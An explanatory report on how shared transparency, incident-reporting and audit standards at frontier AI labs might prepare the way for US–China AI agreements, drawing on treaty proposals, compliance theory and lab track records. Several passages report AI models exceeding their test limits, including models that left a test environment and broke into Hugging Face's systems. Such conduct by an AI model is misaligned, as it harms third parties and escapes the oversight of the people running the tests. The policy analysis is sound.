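# Shared transparency, incident-reporting and review standards at frontier AI labs as groundwork for international agreements

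## What are the proposed standards, and what agreements could follow?

Shared safety standards for frontier AI are rules that several competing developers would apply in the same way. They would cover what companies publish about their models, which accidents they report and what outsiders may inspect. Many current standards are promises that each company interprets for itself. One argument for common rules is that governments seeking an international agreement on AI, above all the United States and China, would need facts about the technology that are now held by a few companies.

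A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are usually counted in China, though it is less clear which companies qualify there because the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the number of companies that matter at five to ten worldwide. The number is small because training is expensive. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as its GPT-2, and few firms can pay for another jump of that size.

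This concentration gives regulators few companies to watch, but it also makes them depend on those companies for information. Until recently, Belfield wrote, governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. New laws and government testing institutes have since narrowed the gap between what governments and companies know. Although satellites can locate data centres, companies are still the first to learn what their models can do and what went wrong in tests.

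### Three kinds of standard

A transparency standard would fix the contents of a transparency report, in which a lab states what a model can do, how the lab tested it and what safeguards it has. The basic unit of such a report is a published test result. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cybersecurity tests on seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests. *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can compare these counts because one institute made them all. The testers had also given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most that the models could do. Readers who didn't know this would misread the counts, so a useful standard has to cover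 test conditions as well as scores.

An incident-reporting standard would specify which events a lab must report, to whom, how soon and in what detail. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its intended limits; a near miss could have done harm but did not. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment without human direction and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed intrusions that had begun in their own cybersecurity tests, Xinhua reported. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2026) separates formal incident notification from information sharing, which can be informal and continuous and which the parties shape by mutual agreement. Comparison depends on formal notification, because nobody can count incidents from informal briefings. Eight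 months before the Hugging Face break-in, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that tracks labs' safety practices, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI.

In third-party review, people whom a lab does not employ examine its models or practices. The review can range from a single test to a continuing audit, in which outsiders check the lab's claims against non-public evidence and judge its conduct against a written standard. The Hugging Face case is a partial example. Two independent research firms published technical reports on the same day as OpenAI's own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but they were investigating a single event after it had happened. An audit would cover the lab's ordinary practice, and a shared standard would give auditors the same access at every lab.

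### Commitments, standards, laws and treaties

Any of these rules can be more or less binding. The weakest form is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires and no court enforces. A group of AI companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which include testing by internal and external teams for severe threats and a promise "to work toward information sharing". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines their transparency clause. Under that clause, a company need not publish what would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it should share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government "as appropriate". The company decides both what to withhold and when sharing it is appropriate. The White House Accord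 on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary.

A technical standard is a written method, usually produced by experts in a standards body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". Such standards are mostly voluntary, but they can become binding when a law refers to them, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. The same paper warns that the established bodies are slow, typically revising a standard every five years. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a standards body of their own, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Labs can also share a rule that no standards body has written, as long as they apply it in the same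 form.

A domestic law binds the companies within a state's reach and attaches penalties. Three matter most here:

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.
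- The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models offers a voluntary way to show compliance.

A treaty binds the states that join it. It applies to a company only through the company's government, so a state that promises to limit AI training must be able to stop its labs from exceeding the limit. Governments often choose a looser agreement, such as a joint declaration, which has political weight but is not legally binding.

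### Possible agreements, from light to heavy

Proposals for agreements between states differ enormously in what they would cost the states that join. In rough order of the demands on governments, they are:

1. Notification of incidents. Governments would tell one another about serious AI accidents, as the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires for nuclear ones that may affect other countries. Someone has to decide which events are serious enough to pass on. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) takes up that problem, and its references include the 1986 convention, the International Health Regulations and the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

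2. Common test methods. States would agree on how to measure a dangerous capability while remaining free to decide what to do about the result. The obstacle is partly scientific. In a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, noted that changes in the wording of a prompt can shift results considerably. They also relayed an awkward asymmetry: a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes cannot necessarily help a novice to build a weapon.

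3. Mutual recognition of audits. One government would accept the findings of another's approved reviewers instead of repeating their work. National accreditation bodies already do this for ordinary testing and certification, through arrangements under two international associations, ILAC and IAF. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' AI governance, counts membership of those arrangements in a country's favour. Membership shows that the machinery exists. It does not supply an agreed audit of a frontier model for the machinery to recognise.

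4. Limits on certain uses. States would renounce particular applications of AI. One suggested pledge would rule out being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or election systems. It comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, who would build on a 2024 understanding between the US and China about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

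5. Limits on training. States would restrict the development of the most capable models, usually by the amount of computation that goes into them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold at which regulation would begin ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, a model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, so all of those starting lines fall below it. Some proposals add higher lines with stricter rules, and one would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵, slightly more than GPT-4 needed.

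The last item covers a wide range, because a threshold can trigger extra oversight instead of a ban. The EU AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a class that carries extra duties. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which an international network of government safety institutes would audit any model above a threshold, along with the lab's security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Belfield would also allow states to import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation, an incentive borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation.

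The order also assumes that states check on one another. A promise not to use AI in a certain way is easy to make if nobody inspects, and Scher and colleagues put their cyberattack pledge in the first stage of their plan, before any exchange of confidential data. A government that reports an accident in detail also reveals what its labs were building, so notification may be a bigger concession than it seems next to a training limit.

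### A light proposal and a heavy one

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write standards: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, who are broadly aligned; a group built around the US and China; and the wide membership of the existing international committee on AI standards. It rates the US–China group as medium for speed of response and legitimacy, and high for expertise. It recommends that this group write process standards, such as plans for incident response and recovery. It leaves safety thresholds to the Seoul signatories because, it argues, thresholds reflect values and risk tolerance. This division is a sensible and modest place to start, since two rivals can agree on what a lab should do in the hours after a model escapes without agreeing on how much danger from a model is acceptable.

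At the other end of the range, the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They believe that developers are not on track to work out how to make such systems reliably pursue human aims before building them. They also think a halt by one country would achieve little, because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the US stopped alone. They therefore want the US and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every state.

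The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance reports, approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft would separately cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully train an equivalent model from scratch with the same methods.

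The draft also controls chips to make the ceiling enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, whereas 100,000 would need less than three hours, so owners of small clusters could keep their hardware without much threat to the limit.

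Better algorithms would weaken these controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient methods, probably its most contentious provision. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to military strikes as a last resort. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

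The authors concede that the plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspection, and that the political will for it does not exist. They outline a staged route, which they call hypothetical, starting with declarations and limited disclosure. The US and China would then exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential systems, including each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and would notify each other before major training runs. Labs hold most of that information, and the authors separately list better information sharing between labs and officials as one step a government could take immediately.

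Incident records would still matter after a halt began. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers when states might safely relax such limits, and treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence that they can, because restricted models are a poor guide to how unrestricted ones would behave and because someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

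Company standards could be groundwork for any of these agreements only if labs that compete for customers, staff and chips can adopt common standards and keep to them, and if doing so would help states agree. Even if labs settle on a common reporting form, foreign governments might not believe what they report. Governments might also reach a deal without the labs' help, by relying on satellites and spies.

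## How could company standards help governments reach an agreement?

Governments negotiate treaties, so a company standard can help only by changing what governments know, expect or want. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that checking whether labs keep their safety commitments, even voluntary ones, could lay groundwork for later international agreements. This might happen in at least five ways, each of which depends on a different condition.

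### Five routes from company practice to agreement

Company standards would help most directly by supplying definitions. A treaty that obliges governments to report serious AI incidents must define them, and labs that had already reported under a common definition could offer wording they had tried on real cases. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, call the underlying difficulty the specification problem, the need to turn a broad goal, such as compliance with international law, into low-level rules for what a system may do.

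Wording borrowed from company standards is useful only if outsiders can apply it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the US and the Soviet Union, on its traditional reading, barred tests of components for space-based missile defences. The Reagan administration wanted such defences. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) recount how a legal unit in the Pentagon checked each planned test against its own secret rules. Tests usually passed because of power limits or other design features that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on those terms. A lab that decides privately what counts as a severe risk would create the same problem for negotiators. More detailed rules do not always solve it, since precision also creates loopholes.

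Labs could also supply tested methods and reviewers who know how to use them. Wallin and Reddie note that developers can publish a technique for checking a neural network without revealing how they made the network capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared four areas of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and judged that verification methods and shared protocols may suit rivals particularly well. The joint American and Soviet work on verifying nuclear tests is a precedent for such cooperation. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are riskier to share, because they can involve sensitive security information. Methods tried out in a willing lab must also work when the host wants them to fail. Reviewers in a lab can ask the staff for a missing record, whereas inspectors in a rival state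 might receive a forged one. The reviewers also need permission to pass on what they have learned.

Negotiators mostly have to guess how much harm disclosure would do. Several years of common reporting would show whether labs that disclosed more lost customers, suffered more break-ins or saw competitors copy their methods. Disclosure sometimes does little harm. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. But labs' experience may not carry over to states. If a lab reports safely to an American auditor, that doesn't show how harmful it would be to give the same report to Chinese intelligence. The evidence could also show that disclosure is very harmful, which would make agreement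 harder.

If American labs reported embarrassing incidents year after year, Chinese officials might come to expect that they would hear about the next one, and the same could happen in reverse. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, sets a similar aim for official talks, which is for each side to see enough of the other's fears and its response to them that suspicion does not become an excuse to speed up. But a record persuades a rival only if the rival can check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, compares a state's declarations with its own inspectors' findings and with open sources such as news reports and scientific papers. Krawec credits this cross-checking for much of the system's success, and lab reports would need something similar. Even then, the reports would describe companies, and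 a foreign government would have to make a big leap to infer from a lab's honesty how that lab's government would behave.

Finally, company standards could lead labs to lobby for an agreement. A lab that pays for audits and delays its releases to finish testing has a reason to want all its competitors to face the same costs. Domestic law can impose those costs on competitors at home, but imposing them on foreign competitors may require some form of international agreement. This works if the costs are large enough to matter to the lab, the binding rule resembles what the lab already does, and the lab's government listens. Thorbecke observes that American developers seem to face the strongest pressure from one another, so they may be content with a domestic law and not push for a treaty.

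Governments may have been able to agree on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because industry was ready for it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites research concluding that the protocol codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That also means the treaty may have changed less than its reputation suggests.

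### When keeping an agreement pays

A simple model separates what these routes can do from what they can't. A party keeps an agreement when

p × S > G

where p is the chance that others detect a violation, S is the loss if they do, and G is the gain from cheating. Rearranged, the chance of detection must exceed G ÷ S.

Suppose that quietly letting a lab train a model above an agreed limit would be worth $2 billion to a government, but that the government would lose $10 billion in trade and chip supplies if caught. The chance of detection would then have to be above 20 per cent to deter it. These figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

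| Situation | p | S ($bn) | G ($bn) | p × S ($bn) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest limit, little reporting | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Cheating |
| Modest limit, common reports and trained reviewers | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Complying |
| Strict limit, same reviewers | 0.3 | 10 | 8 | 3 | Cheating |
| Strict limit, near-certain detection | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | Complying |
| Strict limit, same reviewers, heavier penalty | 0.3 | 30 | 8 | 9 | Complying |

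Company standards mainly raise p, the chance of detecting a violation. Common definitions make a violation easier to recognise, and experienced reviewers are more likely to find it. In the example, these improvements are enough to secure the modest limit. The strict limit requires a government to give up something more valuable, so the same reviewers are no longer enough. If G, the gain from a violation, rose above $10 billion, even certain detection would not deter violations unless the penalty rose too.

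Companies can do little to penalize a country that breaks an agreement. Customers might leave a lab that broke its commitments, but only governments can cut off a country's trade. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI development, the US must be ready to threaten trade restrictions.

Companies also have little control over the gain from cheating, which depends mostly on the military and commercial value of a lead. Quick detection can reduce that gain somewhat, because rivals who discover a secret training run within a month can start to respond then instead of a year later. Chayes and Chayes argued that, for treaties generally, a high probability of discovery lowers the expected benefit of a violation and so may deter it without any sanction.

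The chance of detection, p, also depends on who is cheating. Staff reports and outside reviewers may well catch a lab that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. They would be much less likely to catch a government that told the lab to keep quiet or trained the model in a military facility. A company standard might raise p from 10 to 30 per cent in the first case but leave it at 10 per cent in the second.

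### Two kinds of rivalry

The inequality covers one party's choice in isolation, but each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike to an outside observer. The numbers below are one country's payoffs for restraining its AI development or racing ahead, and the other country faces the same payoffs.

| Game | Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
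|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does one point better by racing, whatever the other side does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. When the two sides make this choice only once, better information about the rival's intentions doesn't change which option is better.

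In the assurance game, a side that races alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint, so each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. If a government thinks the other will show restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better once q exceeds one half. A record of good conduct that raised a government's estimate of q from 40 to 60 per cent would switch its decision from racing to restraint, even with no penalty for racing.

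Detection and penalties can turn the first game into the second. If a country expects to lose more than one point for breaking a joint restraint, its payoff for racing alone falls below 3, and it no longer wants to cheat first. This is the earlier inequality with G equal to 1.

Whether the US and China face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what their leaders think a lone lead is worth. A leader who believes, as Scher and colleagues do, that nobody can control superintelligent systems should see racing alone as dangerous and treat the problem as one of assurance. A leader who expects a lone lead to bring a decisive military advantage is in a prisoner's dilemma. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too, and so calls for a pact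 with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib adds that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The table gives both countries the same payoffs, but joint restraint may be worth much less than 3 to the country behind, and more candour from American labs would not change that.

### Shallow promises and deep ones

Labs that keep their shared promises for several years will cite that record as evidence that a treaty could work too. Scholars of international law have debated a version of this claim since the 1990s.

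Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally mean to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, but they think it is more useful than assuming that states cheat whenever it suits them. They think most departures from a treaty come from ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

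Capacity matters even more when a treaty aims to control private conduct. A government can stop its own atmospheric nuclear tests by deciding to, but it needs laws, technical staff and inspectors to control what its companies emit or what its AI labs train. Wealthy states also fall short. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the US and West Germany, despite those countries' export controls.

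Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties, but dispute the conclusion that penalties hardly matter. In their analogy, a school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and may favour those they can keep without much enforcement.

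She needed to measure difficulty, and the equivalent for a treaty is depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues illustrate the effect of depth with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of retaliation to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent, and would not apply to AI, but deeper AI treaties might also need stronger retaliation to deter cheating.

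The history of arms control gives Downs and colleagues some support. The interim agreement from the first round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the US was building none. The second round's treaty allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these are harder to explain, but suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system was largely responsible for the cuts.

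Both sides cite oil tankers in support of their view. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes's school can point to greater transparency, since an inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. In the inequality, the new rule raised both p and S. A lab standard that required something treaty inspectors could see, such as secure records of what a computing cluster had run, would similarly give them more to check than a promise about conduct.

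For AI, the value of company standards depends largely on which side of this dispute is right. If most failures come from vague terms and a shortage of skilled people, labs can do much to prevent them by setting common definitions and training reviewers. That seems plausible for incident notification, where a government gains relatively little by hiding an ordinary accident. Downs and colleagues are more persuasive about a ceiling on training, which would require a state to give up something it badly wants. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord's commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. If all six companies keep these commitments, they will gain useful practice, but this will be weak evidence that any of them would stop a profitable training run.

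### How company standards could get in the way

Voluntary rules may replace the laws they were meant to lead to. Krawec recommends that governments warn of legislation to get fuller reports from labs, because labs would rather prove that they are checking themselves than face restrictive laws. If this works, legislators may lose interest in passing those laws. Krawec's model is an IAEA scheme in which states volunteer extra information, for example about some exports of uranium concentrate, on top of their mandatory declarations. Only a few jurisdictions have AI reporting laws, so elsewhere a similar scheme for labs would be entirely voluntary.

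Governments can also use company promises to avoid their own obligations. When American steelmakers pressed for protection from Japanese imports, the world trade rules of the time prohibited quotas. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Nixon administration's lawyers got much of the effect of a quota without officially imposing one, by inventing an arrangement under which private Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales.

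The evidence is mixed on whether the Accord is a substitute for government action or a step towards it. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), the president rejected such cooperation and also announced the voluntary Accord. This is consistent with the Accord being a substitute, though he might have rejected the calls anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

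Weak rules can also become hard to change. Members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. AI standards could go out of date much faster. Scholefield and colleagues cite one treaty proposal that would have governments review its computing threshold at least once a year, and other researchers who want revisions every couple of months. Competing labs would struggle to update a rule that often if they needed one another's consent for each change.

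Chayes and Chayes defend starting with weak commitments. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperating on research, exchanging information and harmonising policies. Two years later, as the scientific evidence grew stronger, the Montreal Protocol set a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 its members had agreed to eliminate them by that date. But Downs and colleagues describe the comparable plan for pollution in the Mediterranean as an embarrassing failure, with no meaningful limits on dumping, no enforcement and rising pollution. A weak AI standard is more likely to grow stronger, as the ozone rules did, if it has a timetable for revision and if measurement of the danger improves.

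Another risk is that the US and China develop incompatible standards. Once companies have built tests and trained staff around one set of rules, their government has a reason to defend it in negotiations. Thorbecke reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. A standard written only by American labs would raise the same suspicion. Wallin and Reddie propose working through existing international standards bodies instead, but Downs and colleagues suggest that agreements with many members tend to be shallow. An American standard might be stricter than an international one but less useful to negotiators.

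Finally, audits can create false confidence. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Officials who read in a summary that a lab has passed a common audit may still treat the result as proof of safety. If they then spent less on intelligence or asked for fewer inspections, they would lower the chance of detection that the audit had raised.

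### Companies first or treaty first

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, wants companies to act without waiting for a bargain. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two labs to act without asking for anything in return, and that he wants product liability, not a system of official approval, to discipline AI. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called some of the alarm "a panic". On this view, a voluntary accord that companies can apply now is better than waiting for an international agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Accord "much better than nothing" but said more will be necessary, in an interview described by Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*.

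People who want a treaty to come first doubt that companies can solve a problem created by competition. Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers consider voluntary commitments and broad principles insufficient for a technology as risky as AI. These researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, harm from AI crosses borders, and rivalry between states can lead each to neglect safety. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivalry is the decisive reason, because a lab that holds back alone loses ground.

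International agreements can take years to negotiate. The UN's environment programme convened the first conference on the ozone layer eight years before governments adopted the Vienna Convention. Negotiations on the law of the sea took more than ten years, and the US, which had sponsored them, then rejected the result. A company standard with a fixed expiry date could apply in the meantime and still leave pressure on governments to replace it. But if the talks failed, the standard would expire with nothing to replace it.

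## What have rival labs promised together, and have they kept earlier promises?

Leading AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, so their 2026 promises can be judged by how well they kept the earlier ones. The companies have mostly produced the documents and run the tests they promised. They have shown much less about how they protect their models from theft, and at least two have loosened their promises to hold back dangerous models, in case competitors don't hold back theirs.

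### The first promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the Biden White House. They included having staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and reporting publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief with the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Nine more companies, including Nvidia, Cohere and Apple, joined over the following year.

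Days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum lets competitors pool safety research, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum cannot force its members to do anything.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether each company had published one on time.

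### How well the companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. They used a detailed rubric for the eight promises and gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

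A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. The 2023 commitments also had few measurable targets, so the researchers had to supply their own, and a different rubric would have produced different scores. Still, a foreign government judging the same companies from public evidence would face the same lack of information. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

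It is easier to check whether companies met the Seoul deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in March 2025, the month after the Paris summit. All twelve were among the 20 signatories, so about two in five signatories had missed a deadline that only required them to publish a document. The twelve included the leading American labs, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six.

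Some companies later changed what their published frameworks required. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, citing competition, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, but the same revision introduced regular published risk reports.

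Both changes fit the assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. Neither company thought it had reason to expect restraint from the other labs, and a shared standard might give each lab that reason. But if every lab's promise depends on the others, one lab that breaks the rule can release the rest from their promises.

### The June order and an unpublished framework

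The next common arrangement came from the government, when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 inviting AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. It also directed agencies to develop tests of models' cyber capabilities and to create a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. Companies could decline the review under both this order and an earlier version, which had allowed 90 days for it, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

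The order addressed only some of the risks covered by the earlier commitments. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded from the order's timetable and the agencies involved that the policy focused more on cybersecurity and national security than on broader AI safety.

Officials spent two months turning the order into a framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it largely from unnamed sources, including one who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and present national-security risks. Nolan's source said that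 officials had not clearly defined either condition.

Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited access for the company's own employees. The limit on employee access matters because labs use their best models internally for some time before selling them, and many proposals for regulation ignore this period. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been evaluating an unreleased OpenAI model.

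Several competitors have accepted one procedure, and the government will see their models before the public does, which is more than the 2023 commitments secured. But the framework is flawed as groundwork for an international agreement. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, decides which models are covered, and the process for deciding may be classified. If it is, other governments won't be able to read the definition and so can't adopt it. The Pentagon's secret rules for missile-defence tests had the same flaw.

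American critics object to the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, sees a disguised licensing regime. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models.

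The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pre-release review would be particularly valuable for these models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Open-weight models also include the ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most.

### Three labs plan a standards body

Industry proposals became more ambitious over the summer. In July Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the new organisation would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

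On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea of a slowdown.

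Amodei called for labs to accept common tests and to slow down. Slowing down would be a much greater sacrifice, because a lab may lose customers and staff to any rival that doesn't, whereas common tests take some time and some control over its own publicity. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards. However, the joint plans that followed were about testing and auditing and set no common pace.

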